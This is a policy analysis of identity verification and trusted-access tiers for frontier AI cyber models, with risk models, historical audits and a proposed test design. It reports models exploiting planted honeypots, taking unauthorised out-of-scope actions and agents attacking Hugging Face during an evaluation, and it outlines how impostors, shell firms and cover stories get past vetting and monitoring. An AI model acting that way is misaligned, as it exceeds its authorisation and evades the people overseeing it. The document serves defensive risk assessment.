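OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on abilities and safeguards, with each major model. Its published safeguards have included trusted access since GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability and said they build on those of GPT-5.3-Codex. In July, OpenAI rated the three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and said it had safeguards in place to "sufficiently minimize"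 the risks.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of such a model until it had specified the safeguards a Critical model needs. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that point. On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a Critical rating, after its leadership had found the safeguards sufficient.

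Between those two announcements, OpenAI gave approved customers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated High. The Next Web concluded that the framework governs capability and "does not govern who gets the keys". That is true of the ratings, but trust-based access is one of the framework's three arguments, so the choice of customers should affect whether OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient. The framework also requires OpenAI to reassess when a significant change in deployment makes the old assessment out of date. Opening a tier with fewer refusals seems to qualify, although the framework's examples are fine-tuning, releasing a model's weights and adding major features.

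OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors that block ordinary users from some dual-use work, such as large-scale automated vulnerability research and building chains of exploits. Users vetted for trusted access may get some of that help, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of assistance. Its threat model also treats approved users as a possible source of attacks, including through stolen accounts, work outside the approved scope and "compromised trusted identities".

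OpenAI gives detailed figures for other layers. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. Four outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The chapter on trusted access contains no comparable figures, such as the number of applicants, the share OpenAI rejected, the success rate of testers with false documents, or the number of approved accounts that OpenAI later closed.

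Some of those numbers may be in the internal Safeguards Report that the card summarises. OpenAI withholds details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the methods of an identity check secret, but an attacker would learn very little from a simple rejection rate.

OpenAI planned to start Astra's Daybreak customers on full production safeguards and loosen them in later phases. Verification adds little protection in the first phase, because an impostor who passes the ID check still faces the ordinary filters. It matters much more once OpenAI loosens them. In OpenAI's tests, the Daybreak Blue setting raised Astra's completion of proof-of-concept exploits from 2.4% to 92%.

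Anthropic and Google have also treated verification as one layer of several. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if it could show that other controls provided equivalent assurance. Those controls could include vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging and incident response. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed user verification among possible safeguards, alongside safety training, monitoring and account moderation. Google also committed to reviewing a safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Neither policy quantified how much verification contributes.

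### Four effects of verification

Verification can reduce misuse by deterring attackers, excluding them, identifying them afterwards and making bans last. A risk assessment should consider each effect separately, because each affects different people and fails for different reasons.

Identity verification deters attackers who don't want to give up their anonymity. The threat of exposure is weaker for someone using another person's documents, or for a government's hackers, who have little to fear from foreign police. Deterrence is also hard to measure, because the company doesn't know who decided not to apply. Some of those attackers will use the public model or a competitor's instead, and may still carry out the attack.

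Exclusion works on attackers who do apply. An ID check can reject people who use false documents or appear on a list of banned or sanctioned people, but it takes vetting to reject a real person with a clean record and bad intentions. An assessment that credits "verification" with keeping attackers out may therefore be crediting the ID check with what reviewers do. When an individual applies to a defensive tier, the review may be brief, and exclusion then depends mostly on the ID check.

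Attribution means knowing who was behind an account. OpenAI's framework includes identity checks "to enable traceability". Investigators who discover an attack can start with a name. Before an attack is discovered, monitoring can examine all of a verified person's accounts together, which helps against the split-up attacks that OpenAI includes in Astra's threat model. Attribution does little to prevent a first attack that takes an afternoon, but it helps more against a campaign that lasts months.

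Lasting bans depend on the same link between accounts and people, because without it a banned user can return with a new email address. OpenAI's framework therefore has a separate goal of stopping banned users from creating new accounts at scale. Suppose each account gives an attacker a 5% chance of succeeding before a ban, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who can open 20 accounts then has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

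The framework's examples don't include deterrence, but one of OpenAI's enforcement practices may deter attackers. When an account looks risky, OpenAI may limit it, suspend it or prompt the user to apply for trusted access. An honest penetration tester has a reason to apply, and many attackers would presumably abandon the account. However, an impostor who expects to pass verification would learn from the prompt where to apply.

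### What a tier adds to the default risk

A company that opens a trusted-access tier creates a new way to misuse its model. Identity verification can keep that extra risk small, but an assessor has to count the risk before crediting verification with reducing it.

Suppose that each year 1,000 people try to use a company's public model for a serious attack. The default safeguards stop all but 2% of them, so 20 succeed, and each success causes one unit of harm. The company then opens a trusted-access tier, and 50 attackers apply. Its checks admit 10% of them, or five people. Monitoring misses 40% of those admitted, so two succeed. Because the tier's model gives them much more help, each causes five units of harm. The tier therefore adds 10 units of harm to the existing 20.

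The general formula is:

added harm = attackers who apply × share admitted × share of those admitted who escape monitoring × harm from each success

If the checks admit 50% of the attackers and monitoring misses 80% of those admitted, 20 succeed and the tier adds 100 units of harm. That is five times the harm caused by the public service, though the tier may have only a tiny fraction of the customers. Rejected attackers can still use the public model, so they still count among the original 1,000.

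| Case, with 50 attackers applying | Admitted | Escape monitoring | Harm from each | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong checks and fair monitoring | 10% | 40% | 5 | 10 |
| Weak checks and weak monitoring | 50% | 80% | 5 | 100 |
| No checks, same monitoring as the first case | 100% | 40% | 5 | 100 |
| Same controls as the first case, far more dangerous model | 10% | 40% | 50 | 100 |

Verification looks most effective when the first and third rows are compared, because it prevents 90 of the 100 units of harm that the same tier would cause without checks. The figure could be larger, since an open tier would attract many more than 50 attackers. If all 1,000 came, the harm would be 2,000 units. But a company deciding whether to open the tier should compare it with having no tier, and then harm rises by 10 units. A tier can therefore increase total harm even if the claim that verification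 "cuts the risk by 90%" is true.

Without a tier, a company may also loosen the public model's filters. OpenAI and Anthropic use tiers partly to keep strict filters for everyone else. Suppose that without a tier, complaints from security professionals would have led the company to loosen its filters until 3% of attackers succeeded. The public model would then cause 30 units of harm, the same as the strict public model and the well-run tier together. If the company would have loosened the filters further, the tier reduces harm. An assessor would need evidence that the company would have loosened them.

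The example also leaves out the good that honest users do. Approved defenders may find and fix flaws that attackers would have exploited by other means. For the tier to be worthwhile, these defenders would have to prevent more than 10 units of harm in the first case and more than 100 in the second.

The fourth row shows why an assessor can't reuse a favourable judgement of one model for the next. The customers, checks and monitoring are the same, but an impostor can do much more damage. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company moved its approved customers from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra with similar safeguards, it would need better checks to keep the added risk the same. It could also limit the number of customers, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Cyber.

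Other developers' models can reduce the harm figure. An impostor would gain little by entering the tier if a model that anyone can download offered equally good help. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the competitor.

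Stolen accounts need a separate calculation. Suppose the tier has 10,000 honest customers and criminals take over one account in 5,000 each year. With the same monitoring and the same harm from each success, those two stolen accounts add four units of harm on average. The original identity check doesn't prevent this, because the account's real owner passed it. Hardware security keys would reduce the number of takeovers, and an assessor should credit that reduction to authentication.

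An assessor using Anthropic's 2025 test of "equivalent" assurance has to decide whether equivalence applies to the whole service or to each user. Suppose the public model has 10 million users and causes 20 units of harm, while the trusted-access tier has 10,000 users and causes 10 units. The tier causes half as much total harm but 500 times as much harm per user. A large difference per user might be acceptable in a small tier but very dangerous if the company later expanded the tier on the same terms.

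### When one cover story defeats two checks

The first case treats the layers as independent. Ten percent of attackers pass the entry checks and 40% escape monitoring, so 4% get through both. This is correct only if 40% is the escape rate among attackers who passed the entry checks. Companies may instead measure monitoring on a general set of attacks, including many clumsy ones that the entry checks would have kept out.

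Suppose monitoring would miss 20 of the 50 attackers, or 40%, if the company admitted them all. Five of those 20 have set up a small but real security firm with genuine certificates, a website and a plausible list of clients, and the entry checks admit only those five. Monitoring misses all of them because their requests for exploits look like a testing firm's normal work. Five attackers succeed instead of two, and the tier adds 25 units of harm instead of 10.

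The same two percentages are compatible with a range of outcomes. If monitoring is good at recognising the type of attacker who can pass the entry checks, it might catch all five, and the tier would add nothing. If the same skills defeat both layers, the total is 25. The multiplied figure of 10 is between these limits, and the two separate measurements don't show which is closest to the truth.

The higher end seems more likely for penetration testing, because the application and the monitoring can rely on the same information. Reviewers judge an approved customer's activity partly against the work described in its application, so a dishonest applicant helps set the standard for its own review. An applicant that claims to test clients' networks, for example, has already explained most of the requests that would otherwise raise suspicion.

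OpenAI recognises this problem in its biology safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests separately from training its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards", so that a trick that fools one is less likely to fool the other. The Astra card doesn't describe a similar separation between approving customers and monitoring them. Companies could separate the two by checking some activity against information the customer didn't supply, such as asking the owner of a target system whether it agreed to a test. This would cost more than reading logs, and some clients would dislike the contact, but a cover story written for the application wouldn't be enough to pass.

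An assessor can also test the two layers together. Testers would apply to the tier under a false purpose, and those the company admitted would try to complete a mock attack without being detected. The result would include any overlap between the layers, so the assessor would not need to multiply anything.

### Measuring effort instead of success rates

The worked example gives each attacker a fixed chance of success, but real attackers can spend more time or money, and some stop when the task takes too much of either. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) bases its method on this behavior. It describes a hypothetical developer who hires red-teamers to try to evade an AI assistant's safeguards and records the effort they need. The developer enters this estimate of effort into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the safeguards discourage misuse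 and how much risk remains. The developer can repeat the process after release, as new ways to evade the safeguards appear.

An effort-based model credits identity verification with the time and money it adds to an attack. Suppose an impostor needs three weeks and $5,000 to get a false business approved, and the provider detects the misuse and closes the account after two weeks. An attacker who needs eight weeks of help must get four businesses approved, which costs $20,000 and takes 12 weeks if they apply one at a time. An amateur would probably give up. A ransomware group expecting to make millions would pay and shorten the wait by preparing all four businesses at once.

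This approach accounts for deterrence and lasting bans better than the fixed percentages do. A stronger ID check makes the first account harder to get, and reliably linking accounts to people makes every replacement harder to get. Under this approach, better monitoring also makes verification more valuable. An attacker seeking eight weeks of help would need only one approval if the company never closed the account, but 56 if it closed each account after one day.

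The worked example separates the harm that the tier adds from the harm that the public model already causes, so it is useful for deciding whether to open a tier. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues focuses on how safeguards change what attackers attempt and achieve. An assessor could combine the two models by using measured effort to estimate how many attackers would apply and persist, first with only the public model available and then with the tier added.

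The credit a risk assessment gives identity verification depends on assumptions about attackers that a company can't easily test, including how many people want to cause severe harm, how skilled they are and how much they would spend. Red-team results can also make an identity check look stronger than it is, because testers working within the law may be unable to use stolen passports or pay a real person to cooperate, which criminals would consider. Reporting a range of results based on different assumptions would be more honest than reporting one total. Even a rough model requires the assessor to state how many impostors they expect, whereas OpenAI's published documents only list verification as one layer of protection.

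### Harm without an impostor

All of these calculations start with a person who wants to do harm. OpenAI's Astra card describes a second route to cyber harm, in which the model itself takes an unauthorised or misaligned action. It might break into a system the user never mentioned, or bypass a security control that blocks its goal. Verification doesn't reduce this risk, because the user may be who they claim to be and have honest intentions. OpenAI's own agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face during an evaluation, so no check on customers could have stopped it.

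GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to stay in scope, had an out-of-scope rate of 0.07%, against 5.51% in the comparison. If those rates applied to whole tasks, 10,000 tasks would produce about seven violations instead of about 550. A more thorough ID check could not have produced that drop. Even a company that excluded every attacker would still face about 550 violations if its approved customers used a model with the higher rate.

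Astra's card reports a similar difference between generations. OpenAI gave models difficult problems from ExploitGym, an exploit-writing benchmark, and planted a shortcut, or honeypot, that they were supposed to leave alone. The test ran without production safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the honeypot in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%, but solved the assigned problem legitimately in only 0.3%. Astra never tried to exploit the honeypot. Another test included a message board that other agents appeared to be using. GPT-5.6 Sol took a specified unauthorised action in 52% of the cases where it found the board, and Astra never did.

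Those results support giving the newer model's training some credit. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which could make them behave better than in ordinary use. The honeypot result also covers only one kind of temptation, and an agent testing a bank's network will meet many others.

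A trusted-access tier can increase the risk of unauthorised acts by the model even if every customer is honest. Approved users have fewer filters, may use a model trained to refuse less, and run it on real systems with valuable data, where an agent that misreads its instructions can do more damage than in an ordinary chat. A risk assessment therefore needs a separate estimate of this risk, based on the number of tasks, how often the model goes out of scope and how much harm a violation could cause. The number of impostors in the tier does not affect this estimate.

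OpenAI relies mainly on the model's training to prevent such acts and adds a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions. The monitor runs while the agent works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It can pause or end many conversations automatically, but in one form of API access it can't connect separate requests or stop a series of them. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Verifying the customer's identity helps somewhat here, because OpenAI knows whom to contact when an agent ends up in someone else's network.

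## What evidence shows that verification reduces misuse?

No published study measures how much identity verification reduces the misuse of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a few figures on the customers they admit and almost nothing on those they refuse or catch. Researchers have tested older identity checks more thoroughly, by posing as suspicious customers of incorporation agents and DNA suppliers. Many of those checks failed, some for reasons that also apply to AI companies.

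### What the AI companies have published

In April 2026 OpenAI said it was scaling Trusted Access for Cyber to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams". It hasn't published a count since. About 200 organisations had access to a Mythos model after Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic has not said how many people or firms are in its Cyber Verification Program.

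As of early December 2026, neither company has published how many people applied, what share it refused, how many approved accounts it closed for misuse, or how often verified users misuse its models compared with everyone else. The last figure would be the most useful, and only the companies can calculate it. When OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August, it listed identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations as its controls, but it gave no results for any of them.

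The members OpenAI has named provide little evidence either. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 early participants, including Bank of America, Nvidia, Oracle and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI hardly needed an identity check to know who they were, so even if none of them ever misuses a model, we will still know little about whether the same programme can recognise a dishonest applicant who is not well known.

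Threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have stopped, offer indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, scams and biological misuse. The people behind them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), involved a Fable or Mythos model.

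The restricted Mythos is absent, but so is Fable 5, which was open to the public for about two months of that period. Customer checks therefore can't explain the whole pattern. Fable's filters may have deterred attackers, or Anthropic may need longer than two months to notice an operation. Mythos also had few users, most of them organisations that Anthropic had chosen, so even a weak check might have produced no known cases among them.

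The Opus and Sonnet cases could be more informative because, for part of the period, members of the Cyber Verification Program could use those models with looser safeguards. However, Anthropic doesn't say in its overview whether any of the offenders were members. Readers also can't calculate a rate of misuse from the report, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and describes them as untypical.

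Anthropic's 2025 reports describe misuse before these programmes existed, and one shows the kind of lie that vetting is meant to catch. In November 2025 the company described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, partly by claiming to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. Nobody asked the group for proof. Anthropic would now want an accreditation or a client reference from a testing firm before unlocking such work. A state agency could probably arrange one, but doing so would take time and leave traceable records.

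### Outside testers skip the front door

Outside organisations have tested the models' abilities and filters in some detail. They usually get access by arrangement with the developer, so they don't go through the checks ordinary applicants face.

In April 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, and asked them to evaluate its cyber capabilities and safeguards. "Safeguards" could include the admission process, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the process, and neither institute appears to have published an attempt to get a false applicant approved. AISI later tested the hacking skill of the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

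Government institutes would be well placed to run such a test because they could get legal authority to use false documents and could ask police or intelligence agencies how criminals obtain them. A private red team that used false documents would risk prosecution.

### Anonymous companies by email

The best evidence on identity checks in practice comes from the trade in shell companies, which do no real business and can hide who owns money or property. International standards require that authorities be able to trace each company to its real owner. In most countries, they can do this only if the agents who set up companies collect identity documents from their customers.

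*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) tested whether agents who set up companies verify their customers' identities. The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries in their names to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company to limit liability, reduce tax and keep business confidential, and asked about the price and the documents required. An agent met the standard only if it asked for a certified or notarised copy of a government photo ID.

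The researchers assigned the emails at random, so they could trace differences in the replies to the customer's story. The ordinary customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. One suspicious customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. Another was a citizen of a country such as Yemen who worked for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia, a combination that international guidance treats as a sign of terrorist financing. A fourth customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The table shows each outcome as a share of the emails sent in the international sample.

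| Customer | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Offered to pay extra | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

Across the whole study, 48% of replies fell short of the ID standard and 22% included no request for ID. In the international sample, someone looking for an untraceable company would have had to email about 12 agents on average. American agents were the laxest. In a separate US sample of 1,722 agents, 41.5% of those who replied asked for no documents, and only 10 agents asked for notarised ID. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries.

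The agents reacted to risk mainly by not replying. They asked for certified ID in 33% of their replies to the procurement consultant, compared with 34% of their replies to the ordinary customer. Reminding agents of the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. Fewer agents asked for certified ID when offered extra money, although more of them settled for weaker documents than dropped the requirement.

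A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement, despite a decade of new laws. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) reported that agents asked for no ID in 10% of approaches, up from 8.7%, but cautioned that the difference was small and that the pool of agents had changed. Over the same decade several countries opened public registers of company owners, but owners didn't have to prove what they declared, and the British register included an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

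One result favours identity checks. In several countries that license and regulate their agents, the agents almost always asked for documents. Countries with stricter laws on paper in 2010 also tended to have more compliant agents, though the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. Whether anyone inspects the agents seems to matter a good deal.

The main lesson for AI access is that a published procedure is poor evidence of how suspicious applicants are actually treated. An incorporation agent loses a fee by refusing a customer and rarely suffers if the customer turns out to be a criminal. OpenAI and Anthropic also earn money from the people they admit, but they have more to lose from a scandal, and they wrote their own rules.

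The experiment's failure rates don't carry over to AI access checks. It recorded whether agents asked for documents, but nobody sent any, so it didn't test how well a check detects a forged passport. OpenAI and Anthropic ask every applicant for ID, and Anthropic may add a live selfie, which makes their checks stronger than an emailed scan. The motives also differ. A launderer pays an agent for anonymity, while an attacker who wants an exploit doesn't need it if the account is in someone else's name.

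Criminals can also approach thousands of agents, who don't know about each other's refusals. If each enquiry had an 8.4% chance of success, 12 enquiries would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Only a few AI companies have advanced models, and each can keep a record of the applicants it rejects. However, Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days and recommends it if they have stronger evidence. This is fair to honest applicants, but impostors can also use it to improve their stories.

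The largest difference between agents and AI providers is how much they can learn about customers after admitting them. An agent who sells a company usually learns nothing about what the buyer does with it. An AI provider can examine a customer's requests for as long as the account is open, unless the customer has an arrangement that keeps them private. OpenAI can therefore correct a bad admission decision more easily than an agent can, provided that someone notices it.

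When an AI company checks an applicant's registration number, it relies on whoever set up the applicant's company to have checked the owner, and the shell-company study suggests that this check is often skipped.

### DNA suppliers and a false researcher

Companies that make DNA to order are supposed to know their customers too, and many check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen. With the FBI's approval, a team led by MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 of these companies. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research and falsely claimed to work for an organisation. Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that 36 of the 38 companies shipped the DNA.

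The warning signs were obvious. The organisation does no laboratory experiments, and the delivery address was an office without a laboratory, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Only one supplier recognised the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Twelve of the 13 suppliers in the industry's screening consortium, whose members promise to check orders and customers, also shipped. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes a later, informal test by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which staff also received a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome at a shared office without being asked any questions.

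Esvelt's audit is a closer parallel to AI access than the shell-company study because it continued through delivery. It tested the customer checks and order checks together, and both failed. The AI equivalent would be an impostor who gets into a tier and then gets a dangerous answer past any remaining filters.

The audit measured how badly the system worked, but it couldn't separate the two failures or measure how much the customer check contributed. All 38 suppliers received an order from the same sort of buyer, so nobody knows whether a well-known virology laboratory would have faced fewer questions, or whether a supplier that had phoned the organisation would have stopped the order.

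AI companies' checks look stronger in one respect, since a person using a pseudonym would have trouble with a passport and a selfie, and OpenAI's biology programmes ask applicants to prove their affiliation. A malicious employee of an approved institute would still pass both checks. Esvelt's team also had the FBI's permission, so the risk of prosecution could not deter them as it might have deterred some real terrorists. A test of this kind can't count attackers who never place an order.

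A DNA supplier finds it very hard to monitor how customers use its material after it ships. An AI provider can monitor its customers more easily when causing harm takes many requests, but if one answer is enough, it faces the same difficulty as the supplier.

### Real names in South Korea

The studies described so far tested whether sellers check identity, while South Korea tested how checking everyone's identity affects their behaviour. From 2007, its large websites had to verify visitors' identities, usually against the national registration number, before letting them post comments. Posters could still use a nickname, but the police could find out who they were, and the government hoped this would reduce abusive comments.

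South Korea's identity verification law had a small effect on abusive comments. According to figures from the Korean communications regulator, malicious comments made up 13.9% of the total in 2007 and 13.0% a year later. In a 2012 study, Daegon Cho and two co-authors compared comments from before and after the law and found less abusive language overall, but such a comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the news people were arguing about. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck the law down in August 2012, finding little sign that illegal posts had declined and noting that users had moved to foreign sites the law didn't reach.

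The Korean rule was a fairly strong identity check because it relied on a government database. But people could pass it with a stolen number, a weakness that AI companies' checks share. In 2011 hackers took the personal data of about 35 million users from the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, including the data an impostor would need.

People often write abusive comments in anger, without planning to, and losing their anonymity might make them stop and think. A criminal who plans an attack for weeks has already thought about the risk and can prepare a false identity. But a Korean commenter risked little more than a fine or a defamation case, while an attacker who gives OpenAI a real passport may be supplying the evidence for a prison sentence. Verification probably deters amateurs more than the Korean figures imply, and professionals less.

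Comments are public, so anyone could see how commenters behaved, with or without real names. Verification only made it possible to link that behaviour to a person, and the resulting reduction was less than one percentage point. An AI company gets the same benefit from that link and can also exclude people beforehand. The move to foreign sites is harder to dismiss, because a rejected attacker can use a model that anyone can download.

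### What defenders have gained

Evidence that verification stops attackers is weak, and approved users have not yet clearly offset this by making software safer. Reuters reported on 6 October 2026 that Project Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. Two days later, when launching a programme to support defenders, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Finding flaws had become easier than ever, but the work that follows had not kept up.

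The most detailed figures concern Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals for each stage on a dashboard.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
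| Patched | 629 |

About one in eight reported flaws had a patch. The share was lower in May, when 97 of 1,596 had one, according to the dashboard text quoted on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list. Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false positives.

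Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been far more critical. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, 15 of them new since September. Anthropic's separate dashboard, updated the same day, lists 629 patched findings. Garrity traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442.

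Some of this criticism is unfair. Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines findings as every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has sorted them. Garrity also reads the growing number of duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic uses that label for repeats of its own findings. A low number of exploited flaws could mean that defenders were reaching them in time, or equally that attackers had no use for them.

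Other criticisms are valid. The advertised 94.2% true-positive rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix, and it comes from findings the outside firms reviewed. When Anthropic offered a free scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, the curl project, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity and had nine still to assess.

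OpenAI's results are larger but harder to interpret. *Daybreak* describes Codex Security, a tool that has scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March 2026. Human reviewers have marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. OpenAI doesn't break down these fixes by severity or by whether the customer had trusted access, so some may have come from accounts with ordinary safeguards.

The evidence of benefits doesn't establish that the access tiers produced them. Anthropic's staff ran the open-source scans and OpenAI's staff found the flaws in V8, so neither company needed to verify a customer's identity. To attribute benefits to the tiers, an assessor would want to know what approved customers fixed that they couldn't have fixed with the public model, or with a scanning product that doesn't let them prompt the unlocked model. The 100,000 vulnerabilities from Glasswing come closest to this evidence,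 but the total doesn't show how many were serious or how many were fixed.

National statistics can't fill the gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracked severe flaws disclosed by 21 major software makers and projects. It is almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the 2026 rise, but warns that there may be other causes. A rise in disclosures also doesn't show that software became safer, because attackers can use each disclosure to find the flaw in software that users haven't yet updated.

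### A study that would measure the effect

Comparing misuse among customers who passed a strict check and a looser one is impractical because it would require too many users. Suppose one approved user in 1,000 misuses the model and a stricter check would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a company would have to follow about 47,000 users under each check and catch every case of misuse. In April, OpenAI spoke of thousands of approved users, far fewer than this would require.

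Test applications with known false identities need much smaller samples, because the researchers know which applicants are impostors. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium has planned something similar for DNA suppliers. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes tests in 2024 and 2025, designed with advice from suppliers and law enforcement, that vary the customers' attributes and the sequences' level of risk. Varying the customers would avoid the main flaw in Esvelt's audit, which had only one kind of buyer.

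AISI or CAISI could send four kinds of applicant to each AI access tier, with the company's written consent and legal cover for the documents.

| Test applicant | Identity | Evidence of security work | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest professional | Genuine | Genuine | How often the company refuses people it should admit |
| Real person with a cover story | Genuine | Invented | Whether vetting detects a false purpose |
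| Invented person | False documents | Invented | Whether the ID check detects forgery |
| Stand-in | Belongs to a volunteer, who passes the check and hands over the account | Genuine, in the volunteer's name | Whether later controls notice a change of user |

Only a few senior managers, and none of the reviewers, would know about the study. The researchers would assign the stories at random. They would also spread the applications over several months, because a reviewer who spotted one fake might become suspicious of everyone. Findley and colleagues similarly left at least three months between approaches to the same agent.

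With 100 false applications and 10 approvals, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true admission rate for such impostors was between about 5% and 18%. If the company rejected all 100, the upper limit would be about 3%. Comparing two versions of the check would take more applications, around 200 for each version to tell a 10% admission rate from a 20% one. Defense Access, where Anthropic aims to decide within two days, could handle that many. Specialized Access may not attract 200 genuine applicants in a year, so that many fakes would be obvious.

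Admission is only part of what verification affects, so impostors who got in would then attempt a scripted attack on a dummy network. The researchers would record how much the model helped and how long the company took to intervene. Honest testers would do ordinary work on similar networks to show how often monitoring flags them by mistake. For biology, the script would have to use harmless stand-ins so that a successful test would not produce dangerous instructions. After the company closed an impostor's account, the same person would apply again under a new name to test whether bans last.

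A final group would try the same attack through the public model. How much further impostors inside the tier got than this group would show the harm that the checks are supposed to prevent, and the share of impostors stopped would show how much of that harm they do prevent. If the impostors got no further, the checks would matter little, because access to the tier would not help an attacker.

Test applicants are not afraid of prison, so the study would not measure deterrence. The companies could estimate some of the deterrent effect from their own records. OpenAI already invites some risky-looking accounts to apply for trusted access, and it could count how many stop when the form asks for a passport. Some who stop will be honest people who don't want to share a passport, so OpenAI would also have to look at what the accounts did next. A penetration tester who gives up would probably go back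 to routine work and complain about refusals, while an account that stops being used the same day more likely belonged to someone with a reason to hide.

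## How are the tiers gamed?

Most of the documented abuse of AI access has involved ordinary accounts, which people can open with few checks. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an impostor who passed the checks for Daybreak or the CVP and then misused the model. In April, outsiders reached a restricted cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos Preview, but they reportedly used a contractor's credentials and never applied for access. The one published failure inside an admission process was a technical fault at OpenAI.

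Few cases are documented, partly because the tiers are new and companies that discover an impostor have little reason to announce it. The table lists six types of abuse and, for each, the step that fails, the main defence and the closest documented case.

| Class of abuse | Step that fails | Main defence | Closest documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or rented identity | Identity verification if the papers are false, authentication if a real person hands over the account | Live selfie, evidence of past work, repeated checks | No published case of an impostor, but OpenAI's own fault affected Daybreak Blue |
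| Shell company, or a bought company with a clean record | Vetting | Independent contact with clients, new checks when owners change | A sham penetration-testing firm that US prosecutors described in 2018, before the tiers existed |
| Network of many accounts | Identity verification, then monitoring of single accounts | One verification per person, comparison across accounts | About 24,000 fraudulent Claude accounts, apparently all with ordinary access |
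| Resale or sharing of an approved account | Authentication | Sign-in tied to a device or network, fast closure | Resold access to AI models, with no verified tier mentioned |
| Stolen keys | Authentication | Credentials that expire quickly or work only from one network | Keys belonging to ordinary Azure OpenAI customers |
| Contractor, reseller or product built on the model | Authorisation | Access rules for contractors as strict as those for customers | Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that outsiders reached without facing the customer checks |

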